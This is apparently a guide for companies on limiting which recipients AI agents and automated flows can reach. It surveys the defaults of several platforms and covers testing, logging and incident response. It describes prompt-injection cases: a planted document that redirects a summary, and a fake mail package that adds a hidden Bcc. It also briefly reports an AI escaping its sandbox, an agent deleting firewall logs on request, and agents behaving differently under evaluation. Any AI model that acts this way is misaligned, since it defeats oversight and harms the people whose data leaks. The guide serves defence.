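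OpenClaw (2026), a copy of a test file from the project's code, tests a case where an agent working in Slack tries to message a Telegram group. The program blocks the message unless the operator has allowed sending across platforms. Messages to other places on the same platform are controlled by allowWithinProvider, which the operator can turn off separately, so the block between platforms probably doesn't stop an agent in the team channel from posting in the customer's Slack channel. A single test file is weak evidence of how a particular installation behaves, so the operator should set both options explicitly.

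All of these rules are meant for an agent with one trusted operator. OpenClaw is designed as a personal assistant, and its makers don't offer it as a way to protect hostile users of a shared agent from one another. They recommend separate installations and credentials for people who don't trust one another. A company could reasonably use OpenClaw for one employee's reminders, but its sender controls are poorly suited to an agent that serves both employees and customers.

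### The defaults compared

| Platform | Starting reach | Act that widens it | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack app with chat:write | Channels it belongs to, and direct messages to anyone in the workspace | An invitation to a channel, or a scope such as chat:write.public | The member who invites it; for scopes, the installing member, or an owner or app manager if approval is on |
| Slackbot | The person who asks | Editing a shared canvas or sending email from a connected account | The user, within the administrator's settings |
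| Teams bot | The people, chats and teams for which someone has installed it | Installing it somewhere else | A user or team owner, within the administrator's policy |
| Telegram bot | Nobody | A user's first message, or an invitation to a group | That user, or whoever adds it to the group |
| OpenClaw scheduled job | Usually the conversation where someone created it | A new destination, or a message the agent sends itself | An administrator for the destination; often nobody for the agent's own message |

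In most rows, an ordinary user can widen the audience. None of these defaults requires the approver to see a list of the people who would be added or gives the approval an expiry date. A company that wants either feature has to build its own approval step.

### The sales summary in Slack

To keep the sales summary private to its creator, a company could use these settings:

1. In Slack's App Management Settings, an owner turns on app approval.
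2. The creator makes a new internal app for this task only, and an owner or app manager approves it.
3. The app gets chat:write and no other scope. It doesn't need channels:read because its destination is already known.
4. Nobody invites the app to a channel.
5. The company stores the token in the program that sends the message, where the agent can't read it. That program's allowlist contains only the creator's direct-message conversation with the app, which Slack identifies by a code beginning with D.
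6. Every Friday, the program checks the destination and posts at once with chat.postMessage. It doesn't give Slack a message to deliver later.
7. When the creator leaves the company, an administrator uninstalls the app.

If someone later approves the team channel, an administrator invites the app to it and adds the channel's ID to the allowlist with the grant's expiry date. The program must also check the channel's 8 members before each post. It can look them up through a separate app with read access, so the sending app needs no new scope. When the grant expires, the administrator removes the app from the channel and the program stops accepting the ID.

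Posting in the customer's channel would now take two mistakes, because Slack would reject an app that isn't a member of the channel and the program would reject an ID that isn't on its list. Direct messages are protected only by the program's list. If the agent chose a colleague in another department, Slack would deliver the summary unless the program rejected it.

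## Defaults for email, shared documents and meeting notes

The creator of the sales summary might email it or save it in a shared document instead of posting it in Slack. Google Workspace, a suite of email, calendar and document programs, includes Workspace Studio, a tool for automating such tasks. Google launched Workspace Studio with tight limits on who a task could reach and loosened them within a year.

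### Workspace Studio's first limits

An automated task in Workspace Studio is called a flow. Google's *Guide to Starters & Steps in Workspace Studio* describes each flow as one starter, such as a weekly schedule or a new email, followed by steps, some of which use Google's AI model, Gemini. The tool began reaching customers in December 2025, according to Google's *Now available* (2025).

In the guide's spring 2026 list of steps, a flow could draft an email, but its owner had to send it. The steps "Notify me by email" and "Notify me in Chat" sent messages, but only to the flow's owner. They had no recipient field, so neither a typing mistake nor an injected instruction could redirect the message.

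Documents had a similar limit. A flow could add text to a document or a row to a spreadsheet only if the file was private to the flow's owner. If the owner later shared the file, the flow would fail and record an error in its activity log. This stopped flows from writing to files whose audience had grown after approval, a change that a check on a Slack channel can miss for days. However, it also meant that a flow could not update a log that a whole team used.

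Google's accounts of these limits are somewhat inconsistent. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) says the original product could draft an email but not send one. However, Google promised in the launch announcement that sending "beyond your primary domain" would arrive within weeks, and one example in the guide mentions a "Send an email" step that is missing from the guide's list.

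In August 2026 Google added steps that affect other people, and new security controls. In September Google (2026) added steps that reply to an email, post a reply in a chat, and copy or move a file in Drive, its file storage service. Moving a file into a shared folder can widen its audience as much as sending it.

In late August, Google's help page still told users that flows would fail unless their files were private. In a later version of the page, Google omits that line and says some steps may need the user's approval. If approval has replaced the old limit, colleagues have lost some protection, because the private-file rule applied to all other readers, while the standard approval setting applies only to people outside the organisation.

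### What each flow can access

The August controls give every new flow its own identifier, which appears in the logs. The flow still acts for its owner, but Google promised in its announcement to give the flow only the privileges it needs to run.

Google's instructions for administrators describe a broader default, in which a new flow has the same access to data as the person who created it. Both descriptions could be accurate if a flow can reach only the services its steps require, such as Drive but not Gmail, but can open everything in those services that its creator can. This is a guess, so administrators should plan for the broader default. A flow that needs only a sales spreadsheet might also be able to open one with staff commissions, if its creator can.

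Administrators can instead block flows' access to Workspace data by default, but Google warns that most flows would then stop running, so few companies that want to use the product will choose that. A more practical option is to use a dashboard to remove some of a flow's access or pause the flow, which also stops any run in progress.

The new identities, the dashboard and the extra detail in the logs cover only newly created flows, though Google plans to add older ones. The risk from this gap is limited, because a flow built under the old limits could reach few people unless its owner has since added new steps. An administrator who needs to stop an old flow quickly can turn off Workspace Studio for its owner, which, according to Google, stops all of that person's active flows. This is also useful when a creator leaves the company.

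Recipients can also see that a flow acted. Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)* explains that, by default, an action carries the names of the flow and its owner, which people outside the organisation can also see. Owners should therefore choose flow names that they wouldn't mind a customer reading. Some Workspace apps don't support this and show only the owner, and Google may do the same when the owner has reviewed the action. The label doesn't limit the audience or ensure that readers are cautious, since the employee who followed the Meta agent's bad advice knew that a bot had written it.

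### Approval for sharing outside the organisation

Google's *Require approval for flows* gives administrators three choices for steps that share data externally. Under "Always", the user must approve each step, and under "Never", the software approves every step automatically. The default, "Let user decide", is meant to let the user approve a step once, approve it permanently or refuse it.

For now, "Let user decide" works exactly like "Always", but Google has announced a change that will let users choose automatic approval. A company that keeps the default will then have a looser setting without anyone there changing it. An administrator who wants a person to approve every external step should select "Always" before the change.

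Google describes a permanent approval as approval of a step, whereas a grant lists an audience and has an expiry date. In a flow that replies to incoming email, the recipient changes with every conversation, so one permanent approval might cover everyone who ever writes in.

There is still a reasonable case for allowing permanent approval. Without it, a support team that receives 100 outside emails a day would have to approve 100 replies, which would defeat the purpose of the flow and soon tire the reviewers. Permanent approval seems fine if the reply is a fixed acknowledgement, but someone should approve each reply that Gemini writes using company files.

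The setting has two other weaknesses. The approver is the flow's own user, who may well approve an address they chose by mistake. The setting also doesn't cover messages to colleagues, so the default audience for these steps is effectively the whole company. For example, a flow could send the sales summary to all 228 internal addresses on "sales-all" without this setting requiring approval.

Sharing a flow can also share its recipients. A flow starts out private, but its owner can let anyone in the organisation with the link copy it. According to Google, a copy keeps the original's files, text and email addresses. The new owner is asked again to approve any steps that require approval, which is the right design because the first owner's approval shouldn't cover somebody else's task. Internal addresses could be copied without an approval request, so the new owner should check them before turning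 the flow on.

### Steps that are on unless an administrator disables them

In May 2026 Google began letting administrators turn off individual Workspace Studio steps and starters for the whole organisation, a department or a group. The steps are on by default, according to Google's *More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters* (2026). When an administrator disables one, it appears greyed out, and any flow that uses it stops running and shows its owner an error.

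In April, Google's *Manage access to steps and starters in Workspace Studio* told administrators to block a service's steps through a separate set of controls for apps, which blocked all the Gmail steps at once. The newer settings in Google's *Allow or block Workspace service–specific steps* are better because administrators can turn off a step that sends email and keep a harmless one, such as labelling email.

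But administrators have to choose to apply these controls. An administrator who disables risky steps one at a time is keeping a list of forbidden actions, and a step that Google adds later won't be on it. The September steps were available by default in organisations that allow Gemini steps. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument against access based on exclusion applies here.

Some administrators may also have had only two days to turn off the email reply step before it began to reach users on 14 September. Google began releasing the control for the step on 8 September and allowed up to four days for it to appear. A cautious company would be safer turning off a whole service, such as Gmail, in Workspace Studio until it has reviewed the steps it wants. Someone should still check the settings after each announcement.

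According to Google's *Allow people to create and use flows*, every user can build flows by default if their organisation is in a testing programme. For other customers, Workspace Studio starts on or off depending on their preference for new Google products.

### Webhooks and outside services

Google's defaults for webhooks are much stricter. According to Google's *Allow or block Send a webhook*, webhooks stay off until an administrator turns them on, and by default a person must then confirm each webhook step before it runs. Some editions also let the administrator restrict webhooks to a list of permitted addresses, while in the others a webhook can connect to any valid address.

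That list needs care because Drive, Docs and Sheets share it. An administrator may have added a website years ago so that spreadsheets could import exchange rates from it. Once webhooks are on, the same entry also lets flows send company data to that website.

Steps written by a company's own developers or third parties are also off by default, according to Google. According to Google's *Allow or block Workspace Connectors steps*, so are the steps that exchange data with services such as Jira, Asana and the email marketing service Mailchimp. The approval setting for both groups defaults to "Never", which Google justifies on the grounds that the steps themselves are off by default. An administrator who turns on the connectors but doesn't change the approval setting could let a flow send customers' details to Mailchimp without anyone's approval.

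### Rules that check content and recipients

Some editions of Workspace also offer data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which scan a flow's data for sensitive content. In Workspace Studio, a rule can check a step's sources, its input text and who will see the result. It can then block the step, require the user's approval or only record what happened. DLP does nothing until an administrator writes a rule, so it is another optional restriction.

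Google gives the example of a flow that watches a confidential spreadsheet. When a row changes, Gemini drafts an email from a harmless part of that row, and the flow sends it to a group that includes an outsider. A rule that checks only the text lets the email through. A rule that also checks the source stops the flow before Gemini writes anything, even though the text would have been harmless. A rule that checks the text and the audience stops the flow just before sending, because one recipient is external.

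The check is less reliable for files. Google warns that DLP may not recognise a Drive file as external when it is shared with a group that has external members. Without a resolver, a flow could therefore share the sales summary with "sales-all" and expose it to the 12 outsiders, even if a rule forbids external sharing.

When Gemini summarises a document labelled confidential, the summary doesn't inherit the label, and DLP doesn't scan sources that Gemini retrieves on its own. A rule based on recipients is therefore safer than one based on labels for anything Gemini writes. According to Google, administrators can also use a separate product, DLP for Gemini, to block Gemini's access to sensitive files.

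### Which settings are restrictive defaults

| Setting in Workspace Studio | How it starts | Restrictive default? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that send or share | On | No, an administrator must disable them |
| Approval for external sharing | Required each time, for now | Yes, until the announced change |
| Webhooks | Off, with approval once they are on | Yes |
| Custom steps and connectors | Off, with no approval once they are on | Yes, until an administrator turns them on |
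| Access to data | Broadly the creator's own | No |
| DLP rules | None | No |
| Showing that a flow acted | On | No, because it informs people without limiting reach |

By default, a flow that starts when an email arrives ignores email from other flows unless its owner ticks a box. Without this limit, two flows that reply to email could keep answering each other.

For the sales summary, the safest design uses a Friday schedule, a step that summarises the sales spreadsheet and "Notify me by email". The creator should choose these steps before testing the flow, because tests send real messages. An administrator can enforce this by disabling the other sending steps, but only for a department or group, so the change would affect every flow that its members use.

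### Microsoft 365 and general assistants

In Microsoft 365, the safeguards on an agent depend largely on who builds it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents and automations, offers approvals with several stages, where people decide some stages and AI decides others. Microsoft presents this as a way to process routine requests automatically while people handle complex ones. An automation has this protection only if its builder adds it.

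An attacker could plant an instruction in a document or image that an AI stage can use to make its decision, so the stage should be able to refuse new recipients but not approve them.

Outlook's warnings about large lists and external recipients are unlikely to stop an agent, so a company that wants the same limit for people and agents should enforce it on the mail server.

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can also work through a connected mailbox. For a scheduled task, it is safest to leave the result in the user's own account and give the task no permission to send. If the task can send email, it can reach anyone the user could email from that mailbox. A confirmation prompt offers little protection when the user is away, unless the task waits for an answer. Claude users should also check whether auto mode is on, since it may approve an action they expected to approve themselves.

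### Meeting notes in Google Meet

In Google Meet, the video meeting service in Workspace, Gemini can write notes and save them in a document. According to Google, notes from a scheduled meeting are shared by default with invited guests in the organisation. They can instead be shared with all invited guests, including outsiders, or with only the hosts and co-hosts. An impromptu meeting has no invitation, so the notes go to the hosts and whoever started the note-taking.

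By default, hosts can change who the notes are shared with. Administrators have been able to lock this setting since January 2026, according to Google's *New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings* (2026). Without that lock, a host can share notes with every outside guest from a menu, whereas a flow that emailed the same notes to a customer would currently need approval to send the email.

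A second default controls whether notes are taken at all. In July Google (2026) announced automatic notes for meetings of three or more people, which would not affect users before 21 September. They are on by default for Business Standard and Business Plus customers and off for Enterprise customers. Smaller companies may therefore get automatic notes by default, though they are less likely to have an administrator who follows such announcements. They had more than two months' notice, far longer than for the email reply step.

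The threshold of three sensibly leaves out most one-to-one conversations, but a disciplinary meeting between an employee, a manager and someone from human resources would still meet it.

Together, the two defaults can send notes to everyone inside the company who was invited, even if nobody chose to take or share them. Google Meet notifies participants that it is taking notes, and anyone from the host's organisation can stop the note-taking unless the host has reserved that control. Users can also override the automatic setting.

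According to Google, the email sent to recipients contains a summary and suggested next steps as well as a link to the document, so a host who later restricts the document can't withdraw what people have already received. Depending on the administrator's settings, the document may also include screenshots of presentations.

### Meeting summaries in Zoom

Zoom has a narrower default, according to Stony Brook University's *Sharing Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summaries*. Only the host automatically receives the summary, and can then edit, share or delete it. The host can choose to have it sent automatically to more people, up to everyone on the invitation. These are a university's instructions to its staff, so another organisation's Zoom account may have different default settings.

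Sending a meeting summary only to the host lets the host correct mistakes before sharing it. Caltech's *Zoom AI Companion* recommends this setting for that reason and warns that a host can't stop a summary from going out once the meeting has ended. On Zoom's user forum, DanielCB (2024), in *Share meeting summary*, wanted to check a summary's spelling before sharing it but could find only the setting that sent it to all participants. The reply recommended the host-only option and explained where to find it.

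Universities differ in how much choice they give users over who receives meeting notes. The New School's *Managing Zoom AI Companion Settings* describes a locked setting that sends summaries to hosts, co-hosts and alternative hosts. The University of British Columbia tells staff that "Sharing is a decision, not a default." A lock prevents careless choices of recipients, but a host who wants a team to get the notes every week must forward them each time.

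Even host-only sharing can reach the wrong person. If a host has turned on automatic summaries, the summary starts when anyone starts the meeting, even if the host is absent, according to the University of Southern California (USC). The summary could therefore include what people said about the host before the host arrived. According to USC's instructions, the summary can be emailed as full text or as a link that requires a login. The link is safer because someone who receives a forwarded copy must still log in to read the summary.

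Otter.ai sent its notes more widely in the Ontario hospital case, where they also went to the meeting's participants.

### Why an invitation is a poor record of who should read the notes

Organisers often invite people to a meeting as a courtesy or in case a question comes up, without deciding whether they should read everything said there. In Google Meet, "invited guests" means everyone on the calendar invitation, whether or not they attended. If 20 colleagues are invited to a weekly meeting and 8 attend, the other 12 can also read any notes shared with invited guests.

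People also adjust what they say in a meeting based on who is there. A manager might discuss a colleague's workload because the colleague is absent, and the colleague might then receive the notes by email an hour later.

Recurring meetings make this worse because the guest list and the sharing choice carry over from one meeting to the next. Google applies a host's choice to every later meeting in the series (Google, 2025). A host who shares notes with all guests in January, when the group is discussing a joint project with a supplier, may have forgotten the setting by June, when the group discusses whether to replace that supplier.

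Google's default would have excluded a personal address like the former physician's, but it would not exclude an employee who had moved to another department and was still on the invitation.

The invitation can also leave out people who should get the notes. When an organiser invites a group address, Google requires each member of the group to request access to the notes. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a large or outdated group from getting access automatically.

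A list of attendees would be better, but someone may have left before a confidential item. For most companies, the best default is to send notes to the host, who can remove confidential parts and choose the readers. Sending them automatically to a wider group makes sense for routine team meetings with a stable guest list, provided the host checks that list every few months.

| Product | Default audience | Who can change it | Approval for external sharing |
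|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Studio: notices to oneself | The flow's owner | Nobody within that step; the owner can add other steps | Not needed |
| Workspace Studio: steps that send or share | Whoever the flow's owner or the incoming message determines | The owner, within the administrator's settings | Yes, each time for now |
| Workspace Studio: webhooks | Nobody, because they are off | An administrator turns them on; the owner then picks the address | Yes, by default |
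| Google Meet: scheduled meeting | Invited guests in the organisation | Hosts and co-hosts, unless an administrator locks it | No, the host's choice is enough |
| Google Meet: impromptu meeting | Hosts and whoever started the notes | Nobody, for automatic sharing | Not needed, because automatic sharing goes no further |
| Zoom, as Stony Brook University describes it | The host | The host, unless an administrator locks it | No, the host's choice is enough |

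## Testing the limits and reviewing them over time

Someone has to test whether a program refuses the messages its settings are meant to block, and keep testing as staff, mailing lists and products change.

### Six tests before launch

The tests need accounts that the company controls, including at least one mailbox outside its own domain. The tests should use invented figures so that a failed test discloses no real data. For the sales summary, a tester could copy the task, put two test accounts on its allowlist and run these six tests.

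| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One allowed recipient | The message arrives once, and the log records what permitted it |
| One forbidden recipient | The program refuses, nothing arrives, and the creator gets a notice |
| A list with two allowed members and one forbidden | The program refuses the whole message and names the forbidden member; the other two receive nothing |
| An allowed recipient in To and a forbidden one in Bcc | The program refuses the whole message |
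| A document that asks the agent to send the summary elsewhere | The address in the document receives nothing, though the summary may still reach an allowed recipient |
| An approval request that nobody answers | When the deadline passes, no grant exists and only the creator gets the summary |

The first test is necessary, even if it seems easy, because a program that refused every message would pass the next three.

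If the agent decides not to write to the forbidden recipient, the program's check never runs, so the tester should also call the sending function directly, without the model. The Bcc test needs a second version in which a stand-in mail tool adds the hidden address after the agent has proposed the message, as the fake Postmark package did.

The tester should judge the results from the test mailboxes and the mail service's log. An agent's account of its own work is only a claim, as a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

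A tester can also revoke a grant after the task has read its data but before it sends a message. The program should then refuse to send it. This test detects systems that check permissions only at start-up. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, warns about this fault. In its example, a customer support agent keeps relying on stored permissions after an attacker has taken over one of its components, so the attacker can use account functions that should have needed a new check each time.

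### What 300 clean runs prove

The test with the misleading document needs many runs, because a single pass is weak evidence about the model's choices. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an agent can act differently from one run to the next on the same prompt, partly because models have some randomness built in.

Suppose the agent tries to write to the wrong person with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

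$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is a rounded value of $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A company whose 20 tasks send 1,040 messages a year could complete 300 clean test runs and still see the agent pick a wrong recipient about ten times a year. Lowering that bound to about one a year would take about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6% of messages.

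The formula assumes independent trials, but trials are often not independent. Suppose the tester runs 10 misleading documents 30 times each. If an agent tends to respond to a given document in the same way every time, the 300 runs provide little more information than 10 would, and the bound for an unfamiliar document is closer to 26% than to 1%. AuthorizationBench found similar clustering. A better test uses 300 different documents once each, chosen to resemble what the agent will read during the task.

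Even if a test is varied, an attacker who adapts may succeed more often than the failure rate measured on fixed documents suggests. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the test accounts should have ordinary names and the documents should look like real work. The tester should repeat the runs when the model or the instructions change, because either change makes the old results much weaker evidence.

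The agencies think that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", partly because small changes in wording can alter the results. A recipient test avoids some of that difficulty because it is clear whether a message reached the forbidden mailbox. But the agencies' doubts are still a good reason not to rely on the model's choices alone.

### Testing the check itself

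The recipient check is ordinary code, so it makes the same decision every time it is given the same message, allowlist and directory. Running one case 300 times therefore reveals almost nothing more than running it once. If the code ignores the Bcc field, tests that use only the To field will miss the fault, however many are run.

The check therefore needs many different cases, each run once. They should cover every recipient field, a list inside another list, a channel with no members, an expired grant, a directory that times out and one that returns only its first 100 names. A program can run them all in seconds, so the company can repeat them whenever anyone changes the code. Timing faults are an exception because they may take many attempts to reproduce. For example, two copies of a task might both use the same single-use approval if they run at the same moment.

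None of these cases tests whether an agent can avoid the check altogether. The agencies recommend regularly testing an agent's ability to get past safeguards, including barriers to communication. A tester could run a copy of the agent in a sandbox and give it a job that it can finish only by reaching a forbidden recipient. The test should last as long as a real run can, since OpenAI's model took an hour to get past its sandbox.

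### What official guidance recommends

Most official guidance on agents' permissions is recent, and none of the documents here is binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their joint guidance in May 2026. The US standards institute NIST began its own project with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In October it published ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, had already listed the ten main risks of agents, including the abuse of identity and privileges (OWASP, 2025).

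| Recommendation | Source | What it means for a recipient limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent only the access its task requires | Australian Signals Directorate, Biometric Update | Start with the creator alone |
| Check permission at each action | Australian Signals Directorate | Look up the recipients before every message |
| Use fixed rules to decide on access | Biometric Update | Ordinary code compares the recipients with the allowlist |
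| Don't let an agent change its own privileges | Australian Signals Directorate | Store the allowlist and grants where the agent can't edit them |
| Record who delegated what, with an expiry date | Australian Signals Directorate | Keep every grant, including those that have ended |
| Let people decide which actions need approval | Australian Signals Directorate | The agent can't classify a new outsider as routine |

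OWASP's principle of "least agency" goes a little further than least privilege. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. A draft-only setting fits this principle well because it reduces what the agent may do alone without reducing what it may read.

The guidance is more useful as a checklist than as evidence. The joint document describes invented scenarios and doesn't measure how much each control helps. It also covers access to systems far more than message recipients, and it gives no threshold for audience size. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten of its principles, and it hasn't yet published its detailed practice guide.

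The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which is much stricter than a restrictive default. Read literally, this would rule out a sales summary that quotes customers' prices, even if it went only to its creator. The advice makes sense for the defence and infrastructure organisations among its readers. Many ordinary companies will find it too strict, but they could still take it as a reason to leave prices out of such summaries.

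### What to log

Every attempt to send should leave a record, including those the program blocks. If the agent proposed sending to "sales-all" when it had a grant only for the team channel, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and trigger | Weekly sales summary, Friday schedule |
| Proposed recipient | "sales-all" |
| Resolved recipients | 240 people, 12 of them external |
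| Decision | Refused, because 232 people are outside the allowed audience |
| Grant used | None |
| Delivered to | Nobody |

The entry should also record who was on the list when the message was sent, because the list may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It should leave out the message text, because otherwise everyone with access to the log could read the summary.

The agent must not be able to alter these records. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

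The agent also needs its own account. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that an agent with a person's login can impersonate that person. If the agent sent the sales summary from its creator's account, the mail log would show the creator emailing the 12 outsiders, and nobody could easily tell which of them had sent it.

Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the incident left to examine. Full logs of an agent's reasoning can become very large, but 20 weekly tasks produce only 1,040 of these short entries a year, so keeping them for at least a year should cost little.

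### Signs that a limit is weakening

A program can search the log every day for most of the signs below and send a person only the exceptions.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A grant that no message has used | Nobody needed the wider audience | Ask the creator, then revoke it |
| An approval given within seconds | The approver didn't read the request | Ask a second person to review it |
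| An audience that grew without a new grant | The grant covers a name and not the people behind it | Pause the task and compare the member lists |
| A task whose creator has left | Nobody is responsible for it | Stop it until a new owner requests new grants |
| Many refusals that somebody later approves | The starting audience is too narrow, or approvers accept everything | Read a sample of the requests |

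Interpreting these signs takes some judgement. An unused grant is normal for a task that sends alerts about rare system failures. A quick approval may be reasonable for a renewal that adds nobody, but three seconds is too short to read the names of 12 outsiders. NIST compares overly frequent approval requests to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send repeated sign-in requests until the victim accepts one.

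A program can find tasks without an owner by comparing the list of task creators with the staff directory. It should also look for tasks and tokens that aren't on any list. NIST warns that an agent may find an orphaned credential (a working login that nobody manages any more) and use it to gain more access.

Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls it "authority drift" when an agent's access gradually grows past what anyone approved. An agent may inherit the access of a system it connects to, or a developer may add a tool to solve an immediate problem. Broad access is also quicker to set up, and people seldom review it once the agent works. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used its broad access to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky works for Netskope, a security vendor. The Drift case involved theft,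 not a misdirected message, but it still shows how much harm unreviewed access can do.

### New features that are on by default

A task's reach can also grow when a vendor adds a feature to a tool the task uses. Suppose an administrator approves an email tool in March because it can write drafts but not send them. In September the vendor adds a "send" action and switches it on for every customer, as Google did with new steps in Workspace Studio. If the company approved the tool as a whole, the approval now covers sending as well. The agent might send email that same day, even though nobody at the company decided to allow it and the grant, the instructions and the creator are unchanged.

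A review of the task's own settings would miss this because none of them changed. The company has to compare what the tool can do now with what it could do when somebody approved it. A program can save the list of available actions each week and alert an administrator to anything new. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends the stronger control of keeping an approved list of tools and versions and blocking each new version until someone has checked it.

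That control works for software a company installs itself. With an online service, the vendor usually decides when to update, so the company needs to route every message through its own recipient check or turn off the parts of the service it hasn't reviewed. After any large update, it should also repeat the six tests.

### After a mistaken send

Suppose the summary has reached all 240 people on "sales-all", including the 12 outsiders. The company should take these steps roughly in order, though different people can work on some of them at the same time.

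1. **Stop the task.** An administrator suspends the schedule and cancels queued messages, retries and any work the agent has passed to other agents. This comes first because an agent can follow one wrong decision with others that make things worse, as an engineer explains in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). For example, it might send an apology to the same 240 people with the figures attached.
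2. **Revoke its grants and credentials.** Otherwise a colleague could restart the task with the same reach. The company should keep the settings and logs as evidence. If 20 tasks share a token, revoking it stops them all. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at AWS, therefore advises companies to decide beforehand what they can isolate without disrupting other work.
3. **Find out who saw the message.** The log shows who was on the list when the message went out. The company should add anyone who has since joined a channel where it appeared, opened a link to it or received a forwarded copy. A delivery record doesn't show whether someone read the message, so it is safer to assume they did.
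4. **Recall what the platform allows.** An administrator can close a shared link, delete a chat post and often remove an email from colleagues' mailboxes. A person has to ask the outsiders to delete the message and confirm it, and some may not reply, as the Ontario hospital found.
5. **Notify those affected where the law requires it.** Under the GDPR, a controller must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too. Even where these rules don't apply, a contract could oblige the company to inform a customer whose prices it disclosed.

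The cause of the mistake can affect how officials classify it. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent acts outside its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that unauthorised messages to outside parties can count as such incidents, but actions caused by prompt injection don't, because the agent was following an attacker's instruction. The distinction may help a laboratory that studies how its models behave, but it makes no difference to a customer whose prices 12 outsiders can now read, so a company should follow the same steps in both cases.

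The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but two of their ideas are useful to any company. One is a category for near misses, which could include a summary that the program stopped just before it went to outsiders. Investigating these may reveal a fault before it does damage. The other, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, is to confirm that the problem is contained before agents resume work. For the sales summary, somebody should find and fix the cause, add the failed message to the test set and run every test again. The task can then restart with its creator as the only recipient.
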